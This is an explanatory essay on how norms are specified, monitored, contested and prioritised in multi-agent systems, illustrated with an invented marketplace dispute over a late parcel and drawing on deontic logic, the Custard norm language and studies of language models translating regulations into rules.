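# Using norms to contest the behaviour of agents in multi-agent systems

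## What does it mean to contest what an agent did?

A software agent is a program that reacts to its environment, pursues goals without waiting for a person to start each step, and interacts with other agents. Several agents in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system, such as an online marketplace where programs buy and sell for their owners. Each program acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and the principals rarely all want the same thing. Like a legislator, the marketplace's designer therefore has to find a way to get orderly results from a group whose members make their own decisions.

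Norms are one way to contest what an agent did. A norm is a rule that makes an act or state obligatory, prohibited or permitted for certain agents under certain conditions. A usable norm has to specify each of these parts, and researchers often write them in a formal logic so that software can reason with them. Agents are also able to break norms. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines a normative multi-agent system as one where agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly stated norms, and where the system specifies how far agents may change them.

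The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, uses train tickets to illustrate two ways of applying a norm. A railway that forbids travel without a ticket can fence off the platform and install a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. This is regimentation, which makes the forbidden act technically impossible. The railway can instead leave the platform open and fine the people its inspectors catch. This is enforcement, which leaves the act possible and responds to it afterwards. Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions, because the designer would have to force the agent to act, and an autonomous agent decides for itself whether to act. Designers therefore attach consequences to what agents do or fail to do, and those consequences can be disputed.

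An institution is the body or software that issues norms, monitors conduct, decides disputes and imposes sanctions. It needs a monitor, a component that compares observed events with the norms and reports violations. Boella and colleagues point out that a penalty for breach of contract means little unless somebody is watching for breaches. Some norms have no institution behind them and grow out of a group's shared expectations. A person who appeals to such a norm may first have to show that it exists.

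Institutions also give plain facts meaning through counts-as rules, such as "a click on this button counts as acceptance". Money depends on such rules. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later some people's promissory notes did too, and today most money is data in a computer. What an act counts as is separate from whether the agent was allowed to do it. The chapter in Andrighetto and colleagues includes a borrowed case about a priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple. If he performs the ceremony anyway, the marriage may still be valid under the church's rules, even though the church then reprimands him.

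### Contesting and explaining

To contest is to challenge an agent's act, or a charge or sanction against an agent, before someone who can change the outcome. If nobody with the power to reverse a decision has to answer an objection, the objection is only a complaint. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts a survey by Myers West of 519 social-media users about content moderation. Some platforms had no review process. Where one existed, many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble. They often found no instructions, and some never got a reply.

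Research on opaque AI systems has mostly focused on explanation instead. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) remarked in *Contestable Black Boxes* that the right to contest seemed to have received much less attention in the AI literature than the right to an explanation, although European data-protection law names it explicitly. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, were still making this complaint in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, which offers the clearest example of why the two rights differ.

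Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and explains that the decision took her age into account. She now knows something about how the bank reached its decision, but not whether it was allowed to refuse her. Dignum and colleagues note that this explanation is no valid defence under anti-discrimination law. It may even be evidence for her case. To defend the refusal, the bank would have to show how it follows from a policy that the bank may lawfully apply, for instance that borrowers must be of legal age and that a loan must end before the borrower retires. Even then, the applicant could question whether the policy is lawful, since a cut-off at retirement is itself a rule about age.

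Challenging a decision means questioning whether a standard outside the system allowed it, which is different from asking for an explanation of how it came about. A decision can be explained accurately and still be unlawful. Dignum and colleagues use "justification" to mean showing that a decision meets the outside standard. This is a wider use of the word than the one a defendant relies on when admitting to breaking a rule but arguing that the act was still acceptable.

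Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind of explanation, blur the difference between contesting a decision and seeking recourse. They tell a person what would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved her loan if her income were $5,000 higher. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two ways she might respond. She can try to earn more and apply again, which they call recourse and which aims at a future decision. Or she can demand that the bank revoke the decision it has already made, and the explanation is often little help with that. If a clerk mistyped her income, the explanation may still be true of the model, but it may lead her to look for extra work when she needs a corrected record. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation,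 and they propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

Explanations still matter in practice. The applicant could hardly have objected to the use of her age without knowing that it was a factor. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, finds that both design and policy frameworks treat explainability as what enables contestability. That is generally right, but people can sometimes contest a decision without an explanation. Dignum and colleagues assume a black box, a system that outsiders can observe only through its inputs and outputs. An applicant facing one can still point to someone with the same relevant properties who got the loan.

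### A procedure afterwards or a property of the design

Researchers who agree that contestability is more than explanation disagree about where it belongs. Lyons and colleagues define it as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. They analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework, which listed contestability as a separate principle. Most submissions described something like an appeal, in which the person affected by a decision learns of it, learns that she can challenge it, and gets an explanation. She then needs a clear route to a review, which produces a new outcome that she may also be able to challenge.

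Lyons and colleagues report this after-the-fact view as the opinion of the submissions and are uneasy about it, though later writers, including Dignum and colleagues, credit it to them. An appeal puts the work on the person the decision hurt, and Lyons and colleagues would rather treat it as a last line of defence, behind lawful design and consultation with the people a system will affect.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan describe contestability as "the ability to challenge machine predictions". They want designers to build it into the system so that users can question and correct the system while they work. Appeals and exception handling happen outside the system, and in their view an approach that relies on explanations leaves all questioning to such outside channels. They also doubt how useful explanations can be. If a model estimates a patient's cancer risk from 500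 features, she learns practically nothing from a list of all 500 about why it rated her as high-risk. Dignum and colleagues group Kars Alfrink and his co-authors with Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan. Alfrink and his co-authors see contestability as a means for people to interact with an AI system throughout its working life, and a system designed for it lets users detect errors and record their disagreement.

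Much of this disagreement arises because each side has different people in mind. Kluttz and colleagues write about professionals, such as lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit and can correct it as they work. For a loan applicant, who never sees the tool and learns of the decision by letter, contestability mostly means a procedure afterwards. That procedure still depends on design choices, because a reviewer cannot re-examine a decision if nobody arranged to keep the data behind it. Dignum and colleagues sensibly treat contestability as both a characteristic of a system and a process that obliges those responsible for the system to answer for it.

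Huang and Grote define contestability slightly differently, as giving the person affected enough information to use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This definition covers what the person needs to know but not whom they can take the demand to. Lyons and colleagues require avenues for a challenge and a process of review as well as an explanation.

### Two directions of challenge

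In all these definitions somebody objects to what a machine did, as when a customer contests a refusal or one agent contests the conduct of another. But a monitor, a person or another agent can also bring a charge against an agent, which is a claim that it violated a norm. The accused agent or its principal may want to contest the charge. The principal has good reason to care, since it usually bears the penalty.

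In the best-known case of automated accusation, the accused were people. For four years Australia ran an automated system, known as robo-debt, that matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised alleged debts against recipients. Although the law required the government to prove a debt, the letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues report that people could take a notice to an administrative tribunal, and that the tribunal overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole system. The system kept running anyway. The government conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. By then, many recipients had never contested their notices.

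Robo-debt shows how much the burden of proof matters. Huang and Grote observe that a person who contests a machine's decision generally has to find the error herself. One would expect an accuser to prove the charge, but a badly designed procedure can quietly shift the burden to the accused. The case also shows a limit of individual challenges, because a person can win one while the faulty practice continues for everyone else.

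An accused agent can answer in several ways. It can deny the facts or argue that the norm did not cover its situation. It can also admit the breach and offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was acceptable although it broke a norm. For example, a seller might justify holding back a parcel because it learned that the contents were dangerous. An excuse is a reason why the agent could not have complied or should not be blamed, such as a flood in the warehouse.

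### An invented example: the late dispatch

In a hypothetical online marketplace, seller agent S sells an item for $200 to buyer agent B. The marketplace's norm requires S to dispatch the item within 48 hours of payment or pay 10% of the price. Time during platform outages does not count toward the 48 hours. S dispatches the item 52 hours after payment. B accuses S of late dispatch and claims $20.

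S contests the charge and cites a 6-hour outage. Subtracting 6 from 52 gives 46 hours, which is inside the limit. B replies that the dispatch interface, the part of the platform sellers use to send orders, was down for only 3 of those 6 hours. By B's count, the total is 49 hours and S is an hour late.

Both challenges are present here, since B contests what S did and S contests what B says about it. Yet the two agents may agree on every plain fact, including when the payment arrived, when the goods left, and which parts of the platform were down and for how long. They disagree about a counts-as rule. If trouble anywhere on the platform counts as an outage, S was on time, but if only a failure of the dispatch interface counts, S owes $20. Dignum and colleagues list this sort of objection among the arguments a person might bring against a decision. In their example, a bank has treated an applicant's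 adult children as dependants.

An explanation from S would not settle the dispute, because even a complete log of its reasoning would show only why it dispatched when it did, not what counts as an outage. The marketplace could not easily have prevented the problem by design either. Automatically cancelling every order at hour 48 would rule out late dispatch, but it would not make S dispatch on time. The institution that has to decide what counts as an outage also runs the platform that broke down, so S and B have some reason to look closely at how it decides.

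A dispute of this kind runs in stages from norm to remedy. The institution issues a general norm. When B pays, the norm creates a concrete obligation for S to dispatch this order in time, a step called detachment. The monitor records what happens, and somebody charges S with a violation, which is conduct contrary to an obligation or prohibition that the norm has created for that agent. S explains its conduct and reasons, the parties argue, and the institution decides. It may then impose a sanction, accept a justification or an excuse, or rewrite an unclear norm. The last stage is the remedy, which is whatever puts things right for B, or for S if it was wrongly accused, whether or not anyone is punished.

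## How is permitted behaviour written so that a violation can be recognised?

Seller S and buyer B agree on all the plain facts about the late parcel but disagree about whether S broke a rule. How hard their dispute is to settle depends largely on how the marketplace wrote that rule. If the rule doesn't make clear who has the duty, when it starts or when the deadline is, each side can be right on its own reading.

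### Why a norm has to be breakable

Some designers want rules that no agent can break, so that no agent is ever charged with a violation. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) describes several ways to achieve this. The designer can build the norm into an agent's decision-making so that the agent never chooses a forbidden act. The platform can also control agents from outside, for instance by ignoring a forbidden action, withholding a message or undoing what the action changed. In ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions, agents can never violate a norm (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013, *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*).

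Regimentation makes most sense where the platform already controls the act and the harm would be hard to reverse. If a payment system releases money only after two people sign, a clerk cannot release it alone, so nobody has to watch for that violation. But regimentation also stops agents from breaking a rule for a good reason, such as when a seller holds back a parcel because it is dangerous.

Technical controls also cannot prevent some acts. A hospital can keep strangers out of a patient's file, but it cannot stop a doctor from repeating what she has read there. *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016), a paper on a language for norms, uses prohibitions for acts that designers cannot easily block or do not want to block.

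Large systems may need both to prevent violations and to detect them. The Ocean Observatories Initiative is a thirty-year, $400 million project in which scientists share instruments and data that belong to many institutions. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues suggest a guard that lets only compliant actions through, which can work for participants that are not autonomous. Their other method is enforcement, by a monitor or by the participants themselves watching each other. Violations can be detected only if they are observable. For example, Alechina, Dastani and Logan note that a traffic system can fine speeding drivers only if it can observe their speed.

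A blocked agent can still have a grievance, because the guard may have applied the rule to a case outside its scope. But the agent then has to contest a refusal, with no completed act to examine. Enforcement leaves a record of what the agent did, which both sides can use in their arguments.

### The parts of a conditional norm

To enforce a norm, an institution needs a text precise enough to compare with events. The usual form names an addressee, a condition, an act that the condition makes obligatory or prohibited, a deadline and often a sanction. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, discuss a norm very close to the marketplace's, under which an agent has to supply an order within 48 hours of receiving acknowledgement of payment. In a notation that Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor developed in 2005,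 it looks like this:

Pay-ack(o) : t ⇒ Obl(supply(o)) : t + 48

If the acknowledgement for order o arrives at time t, the agent must supply o by t + 48. Akinkunmi and Babalola object that this rule has no name. Software can infer that an agent failed to supply an order, but not which norm the agent broke. An agent needs to identify the norm to improve its behaviour, and an accused agent needs the name to check whether the norm was in force at the time. If the marketplace repealed the norm before B paid, S cannot have violated it.

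If a deadline is badly written, an agent can appear to have met it without doing anything. Suppose the system records only that an agent must dispatch a parcel before a certain time. Dispatching a different parcel last week fits that description, so unless somebody has deleted the old record, the software may treat the new obligation as met. Tying the obligation to the situation that gave rise to it, here a particular order, prevents this.

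Conditions differ in how much the agent must work out for itself. A driver needs only a clock to follow a ban on parking between 10am and 5pm. If parking is banned from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it stops, the driver must work out whether and when the ban applies. Akinkunmi and Babalola think autonomous agents must be able to handle norms like the second, and most real rules resemble it. Such rules also give the parties more to dispute, since they can disagree about whether the condition was met, for example whether it was raining.

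The late-dispatch norm has these parts:

| Part | Late-dispatch norm |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Late-dispatch norm, with the dates on which it was in force |
| Addressee | The seller |
| Condition | The buyer has paid for the order |
| Obligation | Dispatch that order |
| Deadline | 48 hours after payment, not counting outages |
| Sanction | 10% of the price |

This is a template, which Chopra and Singh call a schema. Each order produces its own instance, which starts out inactive because B has not paid yet. If B cancels before paying, the instance expires because its condition can no longer be met. If B pays, the norm detaches, and S then satisfies or violates the obligation. By contrast, an agent violates a prohibition by performing the forbidden act and satisfies it only once the time for the act has run out.

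In S's case the outcome depends on how much of the 6-hour outage counts. Suppose the outage ended well before hour 48:

| Hours since payment | No outage time counts | 3 hours count | 6 hours count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| 0: B pays | Detached | Detached | Detached |
| Just after 48 | Violated | Detached | Detached |
| Just after 51 | Violated | Violated | Detached |
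| 52: S dispatches | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

The events are the same in every column. B accepts that 3 hours count, so even on B's reading a charge at hour 50 would have been too early. Writing the norm in parts narrows the dispute to a single entry, the deadline, though it does not settle who is right. A violation can also be the condition of a further norm, so if B is right, S now owes $20.

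### What the standard logic does after a breach

A rule about what S owes after being late is a contrary-to-duty norm, which specifies what an agent must do after breaking another norm. Such norms are common in contracts and law, but they were very difficult to represent in the first widely used logic of obligation.

In standard deontic logic, O(p) means that p ought to be the case. p is forbidden if O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", and permitted if it is not forbidden. One can think of O(p) as meaning that p is true in every ideal world, where everyone does what they ought to do. Axiom K allows obligations to be chained, so if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q). Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so if O(p), then not O(¬p).

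Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, set out how these axioms lead to a contradiction, a problem known as Chisholm's paradox. In a marketplace version, p stands for "S dispatches on time" and q for "S tells B that the parcel left on time". Four statements all seem reasonable together:

- O(p): S ought to dispatch on time.
- O(p → q): It ought to be that, if S dispatches on time, S tells B so.
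- ¬p → O(¬q): If S does not dispatch on time, S ought not to tell B that it did.
- ¬p: S does not dispatch on time.

From O(p → q) and O(p), axiom K yields O(q), so S ought to tell B that the parcel left on time. But S was late (¬p), so ¬p → O(¬q) yields O(¬q), which means S ought not to tell B this. Under axiom D, these two obligations contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a system that reasons this way could reach any conclusion about what S owes B.

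Rewriting the rule against false notices as O(¬p → ¬q), with the whole conditional inside the obligation, removes the contradiction but does not solve the problem. This formula already follows from O(p), so the rule adds nothing. S's lateness no longer triggers a duty to avoid the false notice, and the logic still yields O(q), a duty to send it. The logic derives S's duties from an ideal world, where S was punctual, and applies them to the actual one.

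Braga and colleagues find the same pattern in the Contract Net, a standard protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it to one bidder. If the norms require every agent to bid and one refuses, the axioms generate conflicting duties about whether to award the task. Because the logic fails whenever an agent breaks a norm, it is a poor basis for deciding disputes about violations.

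There is also a philosophical objection to treating norms as formulas. A formula is true or false, but a marketplace's norm "dispatch within 48 hours" is neither, because it does not describe anything. An agent can follow it or not, and a critic can judge it by some other norm. Only the separate claim that the marketplace has this norm can be true or false. Those who raise this objection still use a formal logic, but they represent each norm as a point in a model, not as a statement with a truth value.

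A more common solution is to write norms as rules that produce obligations from facts. In defeasible deontic logic, which Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) use in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, a rule consists of a label, a list of premises and a conclusion, and [O] marks an obligation. S's situation then needs three rules:

- r1: paid ⇒ [O] dispatch on time
- r2: dispatched on time ⇒ [O] confirm on-time dispatch
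- r3: not dispatched on time ⇒ [O] not confirm on-time dispatch

When S is late, r1 and r3 apply. Rule r2 does not, because it applies only if S was on time, and having a duty to be on time does not mean that S was. S has therefore violated one obligation and now has another, as an ordinary person would expect.

Rules of this kind also suit disputes. To prove a conclusion, the software needs a rule whose premises hold, and it must show that each rule supporting the opposite conclusion does not apply or that a stronger rule defeats it. S can therefore contest a charge by denying a premise or pointing to an exception, and everyone can see which rule the objection concerns. How to rank conflicting rules is a separate problem.

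Even good rules can leave it unclear whether a breach still counts once the agent has made up for it. Alechina and colleagues compare a norm that forbids crossing a red light with one that also forbids it but accepts a fine as compensation. It is not obvious whether these norms conflict. Similarly, S might claim that paying $20 settles the matter, while the marketplace might still count the late parcel as a violation when it decides whether to suspend S. Some contract languages, such as CL, let the drafter attach a second duty that applies if the first is breached. Drafters should also say whether performing the second duty clears the agent's record.

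### Counts-as rules and institutional power

The rules above use words such as "dispatched" and "outage", while a log records events such as a carrier scanning a barcode or a server failing to respond. A counts-as rule has to connect these events to the words in the rules. In the InstAL framework, which Alechina and colleagues describe, one set of rules links an event to its institutional meaning and another specifies which facts become true or stop being true as a result. A carrier's scan might count as dispatch, and dispatch would end S's obligation. The software can then compute the next state from the current state and an event.

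S and B would have known before they traded whose reading of "outage" applied if the marketplace had defined the term in writing. Without a written definition, whoever programs the monitor chooses the reading, and S may not even discover that there was a choice.

Counts-as rules can also give an agent institutional power, the ability to change an institution's facts by performing a certain act in a certain role. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt distinguish this power from two other senses of "can", physical ability and permission. An agent may be physically able to send a message that looks like a vote, but if it lacks the power to vote, perhaps because it has already voted, the message changes no institutional facts. An agent may also have the power to act without permission, as when a priest can marry a couple even though his church has forbidden the wedding.

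Their main example is a committee that follows *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for meetings. While a vote is in progress, the chair always has the power to close the ballot, but has permission to do so only after a set time. If the chair closes it early, the ballot still closes, but the chair becomes liable to a sanction, which is applied only if someone objects. In a sample run of their program, a motion gets two votes in favour and one against, so the chair has an obligation to declare it carried. The chair instead declares it not carried, and the program lists a sanction against the chair.

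The difference between power and permission affects what a party should ask for. If the chair had no power to close the ballot, a member can argue that it is still open and ask to vote. If the chair had the power but not permission, the ballot is closed and proving the violation may not change the result, so the member has to ask the committee to reopen the ballot or penalise the chair.

### Two kinds of permission

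Permission has two senses, which carry different weight in a dispute. In the weak sense, an agent has permission to do whatever no norm prohibits. Standard deontic logic defines permission this way, and Akinkunmi and Babalola likewise treat it as the negation of a prohibition. In the strong sense, an agent has permission when somebody with authority has expressly granted it. An agent cannot violate a permission it holds in either sense, because it may also leave the permitted action undone.

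An agent that relies on weak permission has a defence only until its accuser produces a prohibition. Express permission can survive one. Horner and colleagues work with an Australian telecommunications code that forbids a supplier to close a customer's complaint except in certain cases. Simplified, two of the rules are:

- complaint ⇒ [O] not close the complaint
- complaint, customer consents ⇒ [P] close the complaint

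The [P] rule works as an exception to the general prohibition. A supplier accused of wrongly closing a complaint can defend itself by showing that the customer consented, but not by arguing that nothing prohibited the closure, because the general rule did. Usually, then, the accuser points to the prohibition and the accused has to prove the consent, so a sensible supplier keeps a record of it.

Express permission can also give its holder grounds for complaint. Chopra and Singh describe a company that stores patients' health records and gives a health coach credentials to read one patient's data. They treat this authorisation as an expectation that the coach holds against the company, so the company does wrong if it blocks the coach. An agent with only weak permission could not make this complaint, because nobody promised it access.

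Custard cannot record that wrong, because Chopra and Singh assume that access controls will always honour an authorisation and so define the set of violated authorisations as empty. A coach whose credentials fail could therefore not point to a violation in the system. Chopra and Singh say that the language could accommodate other definitions, and a designer who expects disputes about access should probably adopt one.

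### Commitments and the state of a norm in Custard

A social commitment is a norm under which one agent, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, a certain action if some condition is met. The health-record company, for example, commits to a patient that if she grants someone access, it will authorise that person within a day. Because a commitment names both parties, it determines who may complain about a violation. S owes the dispatch to B, so a third party has no claim if the parcel is late.

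In Custard's notation, a simplified version of S's commitment takes four lines:

```
commitment DispatchCom seller to buyer
create Ordered
detach Paid
discharge Dispatched [0, Paid + 2]
```

An order creates an instance of the commitment, and payment detaches it. A dispatch within the given interval satisfies the commitment, or "discharges" it in Custard's terms. Time is measured in days.

Even these four lines require a decision about what "within 48 hours" means. Custard's intervals exclude their end point, so a parcel that leaves exactly 48 hours after payment is late, although most people would say it left in time. The outage clause is harder to express, because a Custard deadline is either a fixed time or a fixed length of time from some event. The platform could record an event when the adjusted time runs out and use that event as the deadline. But the code that produces this event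 would then determine the outcome of the dispute between S and B, and the norm would no longer show how.

Custard computes a norm's state from stored events. Its compiler turns each norm into database queries, one for each stage of the norm's life cycle. The query for violated commitments finds instances with an order and a payment but no dispatch in the interval. These queries are tedious to write by hand, since one authorisation in the paper takes four lines in Custard but dozens in the query for its discharged instances. Norms can also refer to one another. For example, the health-record company commits to declare a third party out of compliance if that party breaks the ban on forwarding data more than twice in a year. A mistake about one violation can therefore affect the state of another norm.

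An event that has not happened by hour 30 may still happen. Custard therefore dates a missed dispatch to the deadline, and its queries return only results whose date has passed. A query at hour 30, before the deadline, returns no violation even though the database contains no dispatch. Chopra and Singh prove that the method is stable, meaning that a violated instance stays violated. They argue that businesses need this stability to rely on the status of their dealings.

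The proof assumes that the database already holds every relevant event from before the deadline. Suppose S dispatches at hour 47 but the carrier's report arrives at hour 60. A query at hour 50 would list a violation that a query at hour 61 would not. The earlier query works correctly, but the database is incomplete, so an agent accused at hour 50 needs a way to contest the database's contents.

*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026), which concerns compliance checking with logic programs, instead lets the state of a rule change as evidence accumulates. Stored evidence is never removed, but the software computes each rule's state from whatever evidence it has so far. In an example from the proof, the condition that an event has occurred zero times holds when the record is empty and fails once the event appears there. This approach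 is better for an accused agent whose evidence arrives late but worse for a buyer who has already spent the $20, so an institution that uses it should set a date after which a result becomes final.

### Norms in plain language

An operator whose seller agent runs on a language model can also write the norm as an ordinary sentence in the model's instructions: "Dispatch every order within 48 hours of payment, not counting platform outages." Anyone can read this, and the model can apply it to cases that no programmer listed. Norms written this way can also include terms such as "reasonable care" that are hard to break down into facts in a log.

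But the sentence has no separate condition or deadline that other software can look up. The model interprets it afresh each time. Unless another program tracks the order, there may be no record of when the model treated the duty as starting or how it counted the outage. B can easily argue about what the sentence means, but will find it much harder to show how S's agent interpreted it, especially if S keeps the instructions private. S's instructions to its own agent also do not establish that S owes B anything. B needs a marketplace norm or a commitment from S to establish that.

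When rules are formal, both parties can run them on the same events and get the same answer, so they have little reason to argue about whether a rule fired. They may still argue about whether the rule matches the policy people agreed to. This objection is harder to make, because a buyer who understands the word "outage" may not be able to read the code that defines it.

### Translating written policies into rules

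An institution may want both a text that people can read and rules that software can check, which means translating the text into rules. Doing this by hand is slow. According to Horner and colleagues, anecdotal reports from large projects suggest that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could translate part of the complaint-handling chapter of the Australian telecommunications code.

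The team split the text into short passages and prompted several models, with three worked examples, to turn each passage into rules. They compared the output with an expert translation of 52 rules. A generated rule counted as a full match if its conditions and conclusion both meant the same as an expert rule's. Precision is the share of generated rules that matched, and recall is the share of expert rules that a generated rule matched.

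| Set-up | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prompt only | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

No set-up exceeded 81% precision or 69% recall. The fine-tuned model had the best balance of the two, but nine of its 45 rules did not match the experts' rules, and it missed 16 of the experts' 52. A monitor using its rules would report some false violations and miss some real ones. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

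The kind of error matters as much as the rate. In the final comparison, the models always labelled obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly. Of the fine-tuned model's 45 rules, 41 had the right conclusion, but five of those had the wrong conditions. Horner and colleagues also describe models that joined conditions with "and" where the text required "or". Applied to the code's exceptions, this mistake would allow a supplier to close a complaint only if every exception applied at once. A reader who checked only what the rule required would still find it plausible.

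The models also mishandled cross-references. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for this, but did not use it when they translated those other clauses. Such a translation does not link compliance with those clauses to the permission to close the complaint, so a supplier that had complied could still face a charge.

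Some of the apparent errors came from omissions in the experts' rules. One passage creates a duty to inform customers who are unhappy with how long a complaint is taking and customers who ask for urgent treatment. The expert rules covered only the unhappy customers, so some models lost marks for correctly covering both groups. The scoring also penalised a model for splitting one expert rule into several that together had the same effect. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

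Human experts do not always agree either. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly and about 3% matched in meaning. Even after they had agreed on a shared vocabulary, only between 26% and 53% of the rules matched in meaning. Horner and colleagues write that "each encoding is an interpretation", and in some jurisdictions only a court can say which interpretation is authoritative.

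Better models could remove the plain mistakes, but someone would still have to choose between defensible readings. An agent accused under a translated rule should therefore be able to see both the rule and the original text, and argue that they differ. The institution should also say in advance which one prevails. If the rule turns out to be wrong, every agent that the software charged under the same condition has the same defence, including agents that did not compare the two versions.

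## Which norm applies when norms conflict?

A charge based on a real norm and accurate facts can still fail if another norm forbade what the first one required. Suppose buyer B's next order from seller S is a $200 power bank. S again has 48 hours from payment to dispatch it, and this time the platform has no outages. But under the marketplace's safety hold, an order containing a lithium battery must not leave until 50 hours after payment, so that staff can check the batch against recall notices. S waits and dispatches the order at hour 52, and B claims $20 for late dispatch.

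B would be right if the late-dispatch norm were the only one. But if S had dispatched at hour 47, the marketplace could have accused it of breaking the hold. S could not comply with both norms, so whether it did wrong depends on which one applied.

### Kinds of conflict

Two norms are usually said to conflict when an agent cannot comply with both. Some conflicts are visible in the text of the norms. Braga and colleagues give the example of a soldier who has a duty to kill and a moral duty not to. Other conflicts appear only in certain circumstances. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately when a customer calls and must also serve customers at the till between 10 and 11. These obligations conflict only if the phone rings while he is serving someone, so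 a designer who checks the rulebook for contradictions could easily miss the conflict.

The test also misses conflicts that involve permissions. Andy must go to work each weekday, but he may take a day off if he has requested it in advance. He can comply with both norms by going to work. Yet if he stays at home and his manager charges him with absence, the outcome depends on the permission. Braga and colleagues, who follow a taxonomy by H. Hamner Hill, explain that the test compares statements that the agent obeyed each norm, and no such statement exists for a permission.

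Joyce says that a permission can generally override an obligation, but it does not override everything. In Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, a patient called Karli tells an AI agent that it may share her medical records. She also tells it not to reveal her prescriptions to her husband. The narrower prohibition limits the permission, whichever she said first.

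Conflicts also differ in how far the two acts overlap. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, distinguish three cases, which they illustrate with cooking:

- In a direct conflict, both norms concern the same act. A woman tells her brother that he must help her cook, and later that he must not.
- In an indirect conflict, one act is a kind of the other. She forbids him to cook vegetables but requires him to help cook vegetables.
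- In an intersecting conflict, the acts share some cases. She forbids him to cook vegetables but makes helping her cook optional, and he wonders about helping with the vegetables.

The power bank is an indirect conflict, because dispatching by hour 48 is one way of dispatching before hour 50.

Conflicts between institutions are harder to resolve. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out that agents belong to a single system of norms only in an ideal case. Within one system, meta-rules can settle which norm has priority, as far as the members agree on them. But suppose a carrier refuses to collect batteries at weekends and the marketplace's deadline falls on a Sunday. No higher authority governs both the carrier and the marketplace, and the marketplace will probably judge S by its own norms. S may then have to offer the carrier's rule as an excuse rather than argue that it took priority.

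### Authority, specificity and date

Designers of multi-agent systems often borrow three traditional legal principles for choosing between conflicting norms. *Lex superior* gives priority to the norm from the higher authority, *lex specialis* to the more specific norm, and *lex posterior* to the more recent one. Joyce illustrates specificity with two table manners from the philosopher John Horty: don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. A guest who is served asparagus can choose the second norm because it is more specific, without knowing who made either norm or when.

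Applying the principles to S takes a few more facts. Suppose the marketplace's safety team issued the hold in January, for battery orders only. In March the board, which outranks the safety team, adopted the current late-dispatch norm for all orders. B's payment meets the conditions of both norms, and the priority rule determines which one detaches:

| Hours since payment | Priority by authority | Priority by date | Priority by specificity |
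|---|---|---|---|
| 0: B pays | Duty to dispatch by hour 48 detaches, because the board ranks higher | Duty to dispatch by hour 48 detaches, because March is later | Ban on dispatch before hour 50 detaches, because it covers only battery orders |
| Just after 48 | Duty violated | Duty violated | Ban still in force |
| 50 | Duty violated | Duty violated | Ban satisfied |
| 52: S dispatches | S owes $20 | S owes $20 | S owes nothing |

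Two of the three principles favour B, but that doesn't settle the dispute unless the marketplace has a rule for combining them. The outcome also depends on details that S and B may not know. Authority would favour S if a public regulator had ordered the hold, and date would favour S if the safety team had reissued it in April. An agent preparing a challenge therefore needs to find out what each norm requires, who issued it and when.

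The same disagreement arises between court rulings. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a logic-programming tool for modelling legal decisions, reports a 2022 ruling by a court in Bari that contradicted an earlier ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation. The Bari ruling should prevail by date, but the Court of Cassation's should prevail by authority. The tool marks the result as a contradiction instead of choosing between them. This is sensible for software, because a silent choice would hide from both parties that there was something to dispute.

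Even when the principles agree, they may not be decisive. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that their strength varies between legal systems and that they cannot decide cases on their own. Another maxim is that exceptions must be read narrowly, but this is questionable when the exception protects a weaker party. B might use this maxim to argue that the hold covers loose batteries but not a finished power bank. S could reply that the hold protects buyers and couriers from fires, so a narrow reading would defeat its purpose.

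Specificity is also ambiguous, because a norm can be specific in its condition or in the act it governs. The hold has the more specific condition, since it covers only battery orders. But the late-dispatch norm governs the more specific act, since "by hour 48" is narrower than "before hour 50". The table above compares conditions, and comparing acts instead would reverse the result in its last column.

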